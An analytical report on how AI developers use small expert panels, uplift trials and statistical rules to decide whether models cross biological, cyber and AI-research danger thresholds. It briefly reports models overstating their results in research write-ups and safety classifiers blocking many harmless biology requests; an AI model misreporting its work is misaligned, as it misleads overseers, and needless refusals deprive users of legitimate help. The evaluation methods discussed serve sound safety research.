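Evaluators often write tasks first and then look for a score that would be worrying. David Duvenaud, who worked on evaluations at Anthropic, described the problem with this in a 2024 talk, *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*. He said that a task such as misleading someone can be trivial or impossible depending on the person, and that nobody knows which version matches a real attack. His team also couldn't defend any rule for combining a model's scores for hacking, planning and persuasion into one threshold.

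They partly solved this by working backwards from deployment. They measured how a model did in single interactions, simulated the hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year of use, and asked what success rate would be tolerable. If a developer would accept a 1% chance of any successful sabotage in 100,000 interactions, the rate per interaction could be no higher than about one in ten million. A handful of clean cases could not establish a rate that low. Duvenaud still wasn't sure that the tasks captured the hard part of an attack, which might be having to wait for the right moment.

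Gupta and colleagues derive the whole study from the wording of developers' thresholds. If a threshold concerns people with basic technical training, the study needs a minimum and a maximum level of education for its participants. If it concerns mass casualties, the scenarios must be on that scale, and participants must plan each stage of the attack that the study covers. The researchers then compare plans written with and without AI. In their own study, AI-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material benefit from AI only for radiological weapons. Showing that text is expert-quality is therefore different from showing that AI improved the plan. Deriving tasks from thresholds makes omissions easier to spot, but the study still stops at a written plan.

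Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that evaluators should measure human uplift directly. They want three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The main result is a ratio:

Uplift = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made something possible that wasn't before. They also want researchers to name in advance the smallest uplift that would matter, such as fivefold, and then test whether the data exclude it. By that standard, the laboratory trial was more informative than "no significant difference" suggests, because the upper limit of its interval, 2.62, excluded a fivefold benefit for beginners on those tasks with those models.

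Uplift measurements are still indirect evidence because participants work on safe substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether performance on a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks, and suggest requiring it to explain at least 25% of the variation. That standard is modest, since it could leave three quarters unexplained, and researchers can never check the prediction against the dangerous task itself. Ho and Berg note that a trial may also exaggerate the danger because participants get a laboratory that an attacker would have to build, or understate it because they have less time and motivation than an attacker.

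Trials are also too slow to run for every release. The one with 153 participants cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. One of the researchers on that trial proposes, in a post for METR (2026), running such trials about every six months to check the quicker written tests that developers run in between. If a trial found more uplift than the written tests had suggested, developers could tighten their safeguards. Like any retesting, this works only while the developer still controls the model.

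## What decisions have rested on small sets of cases?

Developers can't wait a year for a large trial before every release, so they decide with the evidence they have. For biological weapons risk, much of that evidence comes from small groups of experts. Anthropic's system cards usually state how many people took part, so readers can compare the evidence with the decision.

Anthropic currently uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

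### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold that Anthropic couldn't rule out

Anthropic had a threshold worded much like CB-1 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One of its tests was an uplift trial on acquiring a biological weapon, with eight to ten people in each group.

A trial of that size can detect only a very large benefit. Suppose nine people made plans with the model and nine without it, and graders marked each plan as adequate or not. If six plans were adequate with the model and two without it, the success rate would have tripled, but Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.15.

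Anthropic also used expert red-teaming, long virology tasks and several question sets. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company still could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it released the model with the matching protections, known as ASL-3. These include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) and tighter security against model theft.

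Small groups were adequate for this decision because Anthropic didn't have to show that the model was dangerous. When a company adds safeguards unless it can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, an imprecise trial leads to more caution. A larger trial might have shown that the safeguards were unnecessary, so the main drawback of the small one was that the classifiers blocked some users' harmless requests.

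The burden of proof has since become heavier. In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said it would treat a model this capable as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

Individual test scores now have little effect on that decision. Anthropic considers a model's performance notable if it scores above 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks. Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 in April 2026, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 in June, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 in September. Only Mythos 5's score on the first task fell below the cutoff. Anthropic found that its answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that earned points, and didn't treat the lower score as a real loss of ability. That explanation is plausible, but it shows that a change in writing style can move a model across the cutoff, so crossing it is weak evidence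 of a change in ability.

The cutoffs can also change. In the test of whether models can design DNA that evades safety screening, "high concern" in June meant that a model's designs evaded every screening method for at least one pathogen. By September, a model had to meet all five scoring criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. The change didn't affect the decisions, because neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 met even the "low concern" standard.

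### Can a model replace a rare expert?

Anthropic has concluded that none of its Mythos models has reached CB-2. A few cases support a claim about what a model can't do much less well than they support caution.

*Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the human evidence from April 2026. At least 12 experts tested the model and gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two experts assessed the chemical risk. In a separate trial, people used the model to write virology protocols, which contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

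The same trial shows roughly how noisy such averages are. Protocols written with Claude Opus 4.6 had 6.6 critical failures on average, while those written with the older Opus 4.5 had 5.6. The newer model may really have been less helpful, but if it wasn't, a difference of one failure can arise by chance. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 1.3 fewer failures than those written with Opus 4.5, which is not a much bigger difference. No one produced a complete protocol, which is better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, though how strong it is depends on how many people tried and how skilled they were.

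Mythos 5 was a harder case. Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Three of its human tests were small:

- Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of AI models, planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper.
- Seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet worked separately on designing a new chemical agent.
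- Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus.

The rice exercise was a harmless substitute for weapons work, and Anthropic considered it the strongest sign of CB-2 ability in any single evaluation. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists and three were specialists in plant disease, including two world-leading ones. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic thought this suggested that access to the model had removed the specialists' advantage.

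With six teams, the ranking could easily be luck. If all six were equally good, generalists would take both top places 20% of the time, because 3 of the 15 possible pairs are made up entirely of generalists. The exercise also had no teams working without the model, so it can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. That advantage may have been small on this task.

Even so, the result makes it harder to show that the model can't replace specialists. If specialist knowledge had still been essential, the generalists should have done badly, but they didn't. Six teams are too few to prove that the gap between generalists and specialists has closed, but enough to cast doubt on a claim that it remains wide.

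Unlike the rice exercise, the chemistry trial had a comparison group, but that group had only three people. Anthropic reported "significant uplift" without giving either group's scores. If "significant" meant statistically significant, the two groups' scores must have overlapped little or not at all. Pairing each of the seven chemists who used the model with each of the three who didn't gives 21 pairs, and a standard rank test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the chemist with the model did better in at least 20 of them.

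In the attack-planning trial, close examination found critical gaps in all five plans. All five teams had chosen the same main class of agent. If the model steered them towards it, the five plans are partly repeats of one case, and are weaker evidence of what a team with a different idea could do.

Anthropic gave mostly qualitative reasons for its conclusion. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers found new, it carried out plans with flaws it had already identified, and it missed how errors add up over a long project. The company also couldn't test any of the biological designs in a laboratory. Overall, it estimated that the risk from new weapons was low, but higher than for any previous model and significantly uncertain.

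Anthropic added extra safeguards even though it judged that the model had not reached the threshold. Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model, had classifiers that restricted advanced biology research. Only approved users could access Mythos 5, the same model without those restrictions.

### Three chemists and five biologists

The evidence for Mythos 5.1 in September was smaller in some respects. Anthropic ran the rice exercise again, this time with five biologists, two in specialist teams and three in generalist teams. The specialists now scored slightly higher overall, although the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The graders couldn't reliably tell which reports came from specialists.

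The generalists did better in June, and the specialists did better in September. With only two or three teams on each side, that reversal doesn't show that the newer model was less useful. Together, the two exercises are reasonable evidence that any remaining advantage for specialists on this task is modest, which is how Anthropic interpreted the second exercise. Specialists still caught some problems that the model missed, such as a conflict between resistance genes that act on connected pathways.

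In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, three chemistry experts rated the model's help on a scale of 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. The median is 3 and the average is 2. The average understates what the model can do if the low score came from an unlucky session or a poor choice of questions, and the median overstates it if the two experts who gave high scores supplied much of the skill themselves. Three ratings are too few to tell which explanation is right, though reading the transcripts might help.

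Anthropic could point out that no expert had yet given any model a 4, the rating for help at the level of a world-leading expert. But a small panel could easily miss that level of help. If one expert in ten would give a model a 4, there is a 73% chance that no one on a panel of three would, and a 35% chance that no one on a panel of ten would.

Even without its safeguards, the version the experts used occasionally refused or performed poorly on dangerous biology tasks. Its scientific weaknesses were probably also somewhat worse than the final model's. Anthropic acknowledged that these problems modestly reduced its confidence. Having more experts use the same version wouldn't have removed the doubt.

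Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2. They objected mainly that the conclusion depended too heavily on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts. They wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts, and were concerned that no independent group appeared to have tested the model's chemical and biological abilities before release.

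The reviewers also questioned one of the automated tests, in which the model analyzes measurements of RNA sequences and designs new ones. The test compares its results with those of 57 skilled people, who had up to three hours. The model had a limited computing budget, and the reviewers estimated from wages and computing prices that the people had received two to ten times more resources. That estimate is rough, because an hour of a scientist's time and an hour of a model's work aren't interchangeable. But Anthropic could easily check whether a larger budget raises the model's score. One of the model's eight attempts already beat the best human score on part of the test.

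More experts would have reduced some of the uncertainty. A panel of 30 chemists would show whether the zero was unusual, and would be more likely to include someone who could get the model's best work. But all 30 would still be judging written plans, so the panel wouldn't show whether a convincing plan would succeed in practice.

### A larger exercise in November

The exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 was larger, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one on bacteriophages and the other on rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from Anthropic's system card. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the phage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model.

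Asking participants what they could have done alone can't replace a control group that works without the model. Experts misjudged how well unaided beginners would do in the 153-person laboratory trial, and participants may be no better at judging themselves after two days of relying on a model.

The graders also estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The equivalent estimate for the rice exercise in June was 72.5 days, even though that exercise used a weaker model, Mythos 5. The fivefold gap must come largely from the choice of scenario or from the graders. A developer that used only one scenario could therefore report a very large or a modest time saving, depending on its choice.

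Mowshowitz agreed that the model had probably not reached CB-2 but objected that Anthropic hadn't said what result would have changed its mind. His objection also applies to the earlier decisions. Expert ratings run from 0 to 4 and report scores run to 10, but Anthropic has not published a rule for turning either into a verdict. It can reasonably answer that no such rule would capture what its experts learned from working with the model. Without one, though, outsiders can't check whether a slightly better result would have led to a different decision.

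The precautions blocked many harmless biology requests. In August 2026, two months after Fable 5's release, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

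### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if either it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI dramatically accelerates the company's progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

For the first part, Anthropic relies mainly on its staff's experience. In a survey of 18 employees about Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it would have a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Surveying more staff would measure their opinion more precisely, but wouldn't show whether that one employee or the other 17 were right.

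METR and Epoch AI also tested Mythos Preview on an unpublished research problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. All five insights came from one project, so the result is closer to a single case than to a doubling measured over five observations. It shows that the model could find several ideas that were not in its training data, but not how often it would do so on other projects. The testers had very little time, so a longer test might have produced a better result.

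People often cite two later studies as reasons to doubt that AI can do such research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

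The study is almost worthless as an estimate of how often models would succeed at this kind of task, because one failure gives a 95% upper bound of 95% on the success rate. The size of the shortfall is more informative, since neither model came close. But the comparison was demanding, because Epoch picked a method that had worked, and presumably many human researchers had tried other ideas that didn't. A typical research team given the same budget might also have achieved only a fraction of the gain. The result shows that the models couldn't match one notable human success, not that they were worse than most researchers.

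Epoch also tried two newer models that already knew of the method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that having the idea wasn't the only difficulty. A case like this also quickly stops testing whether models can come up with the idea, because newer models already know it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers hadn't been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two cases are enough to show that agents can carry out the engineering for a real study. They are weak evidence that agents can't produce acceptable research, because even a model that succeeded on 70% of such questions would fail both 9% of the time. The judges knew the questions unusually well, which made them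 good at spotting errors but may have led them to expect an approach like their own.

Neither study measured whether AI was accelerating progress at a developer, which is the second part of Anthropic's threshold. An index of benchmark scores suggested that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 around the time of Mythos Preview, depending on the date chosen as the turning point. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research, but with less confidence than it had for any earlier model.

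METR then spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

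Those figures fall on both sides of Anthropic's threshold. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Applying the same share to the ends of METR's range gives 1.1 and 2.5. More interviews wouldn't narrow this range much, because it comes mostly from the choice of analysis.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These positions are compatible because such a threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. Outsiders can't easily judge the dispute. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),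 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again concluded that the AI research threshold had not been reached. Mowshowitz rejected this conclusion, citing METR's estimate, but accepted the biological one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to both the AI research threshold and the one for new biological and chemical weapons, so "not reached" may not refer to exactly the same standard in different months.

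### Two bugs and a restricted release

Cybersecurity decisions have more often rested on successes. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners who would use it to defend computer systems. According to *Section 1* of the online summary, the model's hacking ability prompted this restriction, which Anthropic's safety policy did not require.

The published evidence included the Firefox test. Nearly all of the model's successful attacks in that test used the same two bugs, so as a measure of how much software the model could attack, the test was closer to two cases than to 50. Two cases were informative enough for the decision to restrict access, because a working attack on a widely used browser is dangerous even if the model fails everywhere else. But they would have been a poor basis for predicting how well the model would do against a bank or a power company.

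When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in September, it had to show that the model met the threshold. A single success would not have met OpenAI's definition, but the company didn't need to estimate an average success rate, because failures on other systems would not have cancelled the successes. The Hugging Face break-in two months earlier had already shown that OpenAI's models could attack a real company's systems, although one incident couldn't show that they could do this to many companies.

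A mistaken decision to add safeguards is also less serious. If OpenAI overestimated Astra, it spent money during development on safeguards that it could have postponed, whereas Anthropic may have given vetted users access to a more dangerous model than it realised if it underestimated Mythos 5.1's biological abilities.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has not reached"

The decisions differ mainly in what the developer had to establish.

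| Decision | What the developer had to establish | Evidence from few people or cases |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | The threshold could not be ruled out | 8 to 10 people per group |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | The model had dangerous hacking skills | Firefox attacks that mostly used two bugs |
| Extra biology safeguards for Mythos 5 | The model might be close to CB-2 | Six teams in the rice exercise |
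| Astra at OpenAI's Critical level | The threshold had been reached | Successful attacks on several systems |
| Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 | The threshold had not been reached | Three chemistry experts, five biologists |
| Mythos 5.1 below the AI research threshold | The threshold had not been reached | Staff experience and examples of poor work |

In the first four decisions, weak evidence of danger or a few clear successes led to more protection. The last two used small sets as evidence that a model lacked an ability, and outside reviewers have disputed these decisions or accepted them only with reservations. Anthropic reduced its dependence on the CB-2 verdict by keeping the extra biology safeguards on Fable 5.1. If the three chemists and five biologists missed something, those safeguards would still limit what most users could do with the model.

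Developers can also call a result inconclusive. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models had begun to reach the top of the scale and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to doubt the score, but a low score against simulated people would have been just as doubtful. A developer that questions only the alarming results will report "has not reached" more often than its evidence justifies. On the virology tasks, however, Anthropic set aside a reassuring score and kept the safeguards.

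## How much evidence does each kind of decision need?

The evidence that led Anthropic to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 would not have justified releasing the model without them. A needless safeguard blocks some harmless requests, but a dangerous model without safeguards could help someone kill many people. A developer that can even roughly estimate that difference can calculate how much evidence it needs for each decision.

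### The loss-ratio rule

A developer that releases a model may be releasing a dangerous one, and a developer that holds a model back may be delaying a harmless one. Kaur divides the cost of a dangerous release by the cost of a needless delay and calls the result the loss ratio, L. Let P be the probability, given the test results, that the model is dangerous. Releasing it is the cheaper choice on average only if P × L is no more than 1 − P, or:

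P ÷ (1 − P) ≤ 1/L

The left side is the odds of danger after the tests. These equal the odds before the tests multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, so a clean result justifies release only if:

Likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (L × prior odds)

If a dangerous release would do 100 times as much harm as a needless delay, and the developer initially thought the model was as likely to be dangerous as not, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or lower to justify release. A ratio of 0.01 would cut the probability of danger from 50% to about 1%. The number of clean cases needed depends on how often a dangerous model would succeed. The figures in the last three rows of the table are Kaur's.

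| Success rate of a dangerous model | Success rate of an acceptable model | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 8 |
| 20% | 2% | 23 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 92,097 |

A small case series can therefore justify a release, but only if a dangerous model would succeed at such tasks fairly often. The developer must also be almost certain that nothing hid the model's ability. Even a 2% chance that something did would keep the likelihood ratio above 0.01, however many cases the model failed.

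The prior odds matter as much as L. A developer that starts with a 10% probability of danger needs a likelihood ratio of 0.09 or lower. One that starts at 1% needs 0.99 or lower, which almost any clean result would provide. Two people can read the same results, agree on the costs and still disagree about the release. Kaur wants developers to report both L and the prior odds with every clean result. Developers should also choose both values before testing, because choosing them afterwards would let them justify almost any release.

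Other fields use the same rule. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to donated kidneys, which hospitals usually offer to patients in a fixed order. In its main results, wrongly keeping a kidney in that order counts as twice as bad as wrongly taking it out, so a kidney stays in the order only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that it belongs there. The harm from a wrong decision is harder to estimate for AI models. A pandemic could easily be far more than 100 times as bad as a few months' delay, so L = 100 is an illustration and may be much too low.

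### One result and four decisions

Suppose a model solves 2 of 10 hand-written hacking tasks, and assume for simplicity that a dangerous model would solve 30% of such tasks and a harmless one 5%. A score of 2 is then about three times as likely from a dangerous model (23%) as from a harmless one (7.5%). Someone who started with a 50% probability of danger should now be at 76%, and someone who started at 10% should be at 26%.

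The developer could respond to this result in four ways. The table uses invented loss ratios, in which the loss from more testing is a tenth of the loss from unnecessary safeguards, and publishing a dangerous model's weights (the file of numbers needed to run it) does ten times as much harm as releasing it without safeguards.

| Decision | Assumed loss ratio | Justified if the probability of danger is |
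|---|---|---|
| Commission more tests | 1,000 | at least 0.1% |
| Add safeguards | 100 | at least 1% |
| Release without safeguards | 100 | at most 1% |
| Publish the weights | 1,000 | at most 0.1% |

Both 26% and 76% are far above 1%, so the developer should add safeguards. More tests are also worth running if some possible result would change what the developer does. Neither decision needs good evidence. If harmless models solved 10% of such tasks instead of 5%, a score of 2 would hardly distinguish them from dangerous ones, and the person who started at 10% would end at 12%, which is still well above 1%. The initial 10% would have justified safeguards before anyone ran a test, so the main use of testing here is to find out whether the developer can do without them.

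To justify releasing the model without safeguards, the tests would have to bring the probability of danger below 1%. Starting from even odds, the model would have to fail another 19 tasks in a row. Publishing the weights would take 27 consecutive failures, or more if attackers can retry without limit, because a lower success rate would then be dangerous. If a 10% success rate were dangerous and a 1% rate harmless, publishing would take 113 consecutive failures.

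Even those numbers are too favorable, because the model has already solved two dangerous tasks and failing others doesn't take that ability away. If the two tasks matter to a real attack, a developer that wants to publish the weights needs a different argument, such as that attackers can already do the same with other models. Google's framework allows for this argument, stating that Google's own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models are publicly available with few protections.

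*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports the same score for a real model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. The exact interval for its success rate is 3% to 56%. All ten attempts were on one network, so they amount to one case, and the interval doesn't apply to other networks. But the result was strong enough evidence for OpenAI's decision to add safeguards and an access programme for trusted users.

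Anterola and colleagues also estimate how much the method of release matters. They multiply a model's expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers. The factor is lower if only vetted users have access, and it can be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because people can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its protections. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public-access level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They call this figure illustrative because they chose most of the inputs themselves. They are more confident that public access without further protection would add more than $1 billion a year in harm, since that result holds across the whole range of estimates they considered for the cost of cybercrime.

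### How cancer doctors raise a dose after three patients

Cancer researchers routinely make risky decisions with three or six patients. When they first give a new drug to people, they need to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate, and *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* calls the 3+3 design the most common way to do this in oncology. Doctors give three patients the starting dose and watch for dose-limiting toxicity, meaning side effects severe enough to rule out a higher dose. What they do next depends on the count:

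- If none of the three has such a reaction, the next three patients get a higher dose.
- If one does, three more patients get the same dose. The dose goes up only if none of them reacts.
- If two or more react, escalation stops, and researchers usually recommend the dose below.

If a dose is toxic to a share p of patients, the chance of moving up from it is:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

Doctors go on to a higher dose if none of three patients reacts, or if exactly one does and the next three don't. For a dose that is toxic to 30% of patients, the chance of this is 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343 = 0.494. Doctors therefore raise the dose about 49% of the time, although 30% is already near the top of the range that researchers usually aim for. At a dose that is toxic to half of all patients, they still raise it 17% of the time.

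This is a very poor test of whether a dose is safe. Doctors tolerate it partly because the design gives them several chances to catch a mistake. If three successive doses are toxic to 10%, 30% and 50% of patients, the chance of getting past all three is 0.91 × 0.49 × 0.17, or about 8%. Doses also rise in small steps from a starting dose that animal studies suggest is safe. According to *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials*, each increase is proportionally smaller than the one before.

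Patients in dose-finding trials are closely watched volunteers, and doctors can stop the drug. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* describes a version in which patients enter one at a time, at least seven days apart, so that doctors can spot a severe early reaction before treating the next person. In *A phase I study of pazopanib*, Chow, Santana-Davila and colleagues (2017) used a 3+3 design to test a thyroid cancer drug combined with radioactive iodine. They planned to raise the radiation dose from 50 to 100, 125 and then 150 rads, which was still below the usual limit for iodine alone. The first patient developed severe fatigue and an irregular heartbeat, so they expanded the group to six. After more serious side effects and slow recruitment, they dropped the combination without trying the higher doses. No patient died during the study.

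Developers can copy parts of this by giving a model to a few trusted testers, then to vetted users, then to the public, and watching for misuse at each stage. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. It also commits the developers that sign it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable. These measures don't work once a model's weights are public.

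The analogy to drug trials is weakest for rare catastrophes. Six patients are informative about a reaction that affects 30% of people, but if a drug killed 1% of the people who took it, doctors would still raise the dose 99.9% of the time. If one user in 100,000 would try to build a weapon, a trial release to 1,000 people would include no such user 99% of the time. Even if it did include one, monitoring might detect the attempt too late. Developers also have less control over the size of each step than doctors have over a dose, because they find out how capable a new model is only after training it.

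### A formal test for uplift

Another approach is to fix in advance what would count as proof of danger. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon made one of the largest attempts in a July 2026 study. They recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science and gave them fictional attacks to plan, with one scenario each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group used only the internet, and another used an unreleased AI model. A third group used the internet on the first day, then revised their plans with the model on the second.

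This design measures how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch by comparing plans written with and without it. Comparing the third group's two drafts shows how much the model helps people improve an existing plan, although they might also improve it on a second day without any help. The expert graders scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

The researchers call an improvement material if it meets two conditions in both comparisons. It must be statistically significant after correction for the number of measures tested, and it must be at least 10% of the scale. For an overall finding of uplift, the model must also pass three further tests:

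- Experts rate at least 10% of the conversations as equal to expert instruction.
- For more than 70% of the plans made with its help, the model gives practical technical instructions at least once.
- The plans' estimated chances of success exceed a benchmark based on past attacks.

Only the radiological scenario met all the criteria. Experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 23% or more in that scenario, compared with 7% in the biological one. Amazon then trained the model not to give the types of help the study had found and updated its content filter. When the researchers retested the model with the same framework, it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

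For every type of weapon, 96% to 98% of the plans made with the model involved practical instructions from it, so the criterion of practical instruction didn't distinguish between the types. All four types also met the criterion for expert-level instruction, which 19% to 69% of conversations reached. The radiological finding therefore depended on the improvement in the plans and their estimated chance of success.

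The framework is much better at confirming uplift than at ruling it out. Suppose scores on a 100-point measure have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researchers correct for 30 measures. With 45 people using the model and 90 without it, a true improvement of 10 points on one measure would pass the first comparison only about a third of the time, and it would then have to pass the second. Failing to confirm uplift is therefore weak evidence of safety, and by the loss-ratio rule it wouldn't justify removing safeguards. Amazon seems to have recognised this, since it also added protections where results had only come close to the threshold. For each type of weapon, more than 100 people planned an attack, but they all planned the same one, so the study has only one case per type.

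### Alarms below the dangerous level

Developers can allow for the weakness of their tests by setting an alarm below the capability level they consider dangerous. Manufacturers do something similar when they reject parts that measure only just inside the permitted limit. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes these margins, called guard bands, as approximations to a rule based on the costs of accepting a bad part and rejecting a good one.

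A lower alarm threshold misses fewer dangerous models but flags more harmless ones. The table shows this tradeoff for ten tasks, assuming that a dangerous model would solve 50% of such tasks and a harmless one would solve 10%.

| Successes that set off the alarm | Dangerous models missed | False alarms for harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.1% | 65% |
| 2 or more | 1% | 26% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 7% |
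| 5 or more | 38% | 0.2% |

An alarm at five successes misses more than a third of dangerous models, even though five in ten is the dangerous rate. The best setting depends on L. If dangerous and harmless models are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, the best setting is three successes. If L is 10, it is two, and if L is 100, it is one. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that the same detector should become more prone to false alarms as the stakes rise, and that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold, a fault shared by any rule that applies one cutoff to every release.

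An alarm also has to allow for progress between tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model danger as a single scale, with tests spread along it. A test can detect only a level the model has already reached, and it may fail to do that. If the tests are equally sensitive everywhere, with a detection rate of r per unit of the scale, the chance of having noticed that a model is past a given point depends on how far past it is (d):

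Chance of detection = 1 − e^(−rd)

If the alarm is set exactly at the dangerous level, d is zero when a model reaches that level, so the alarm has no chance of having gone off by then. For a 95% chance of a warning by that point, the alarm must be set 3/r below the dangerous level. If the tests become half as sensitive, this margin has to double. Real capabilities don't lie on a single scale, as this calculation assumes, but it shows why a developer with weak tests needs a wider margin.

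In the simulated corporate network, an earlier alarm might have helped. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 16 in February 2026. Neither finished the attack, but Mythos Preview, released in April, finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in an early test and 6 of 10 in a later one. A developer watching only for completed attacks would have had no warning, but an alarm set at half the steps would have gone off in February.

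Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum alarm for all developers that goes off when the lower end of the exact confidence interval for the rate of completed attacks is above zero. A single success is enough to set it off (1 in 10 gives a lower end of 0.25%), although they say the rule stops the alarm from depending on one lucky success. The rule is still defensible as an alarm with a very low threshold, because no model had completed the attack before 2026. They also fix the amount of computing the model may use, because success rates were still rising at the largest amount tested.

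According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical blog post, the margin in Google's early framework had to cover a sixfold increase in effective training compute, which includes gains from better algorithms. Under the current version, Google may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress makes the margin too small. It may also move a threshold after an alarm if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable if the alarm was false, but a developer that raises the threshold after every alarm will eventually have no margin left.

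The European code requires a safety margin too. The margin must account for capability gains after testing, poor elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past and the possibility that someone will bypass the safeguards. The developer chooses the size of the margin, which must be appropriate for the risk.

### The dispute over how cautious to be

Google argues that protections should be proportionate to a model's expected impact and should balance safety with innovation. It is willing to publish a model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. A low alarm threshold can block useful work, including work that may improve safety. For example, a model that finds security flaws can help a company fix them, so restricting the model can leave the company more exposed.

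Anterola and colleagues concede that their estimate of harm leaves out these defensive benefits. They estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm. Of that, $49.65 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think AI already helps defenders most. If defensive uses cancelled all the harm from common crimes, $18.25 billion a year would remain. On their assumptions, counting the benefits would weaken the case for restricting access but not overturn it, though a critic could choose different assumptions.

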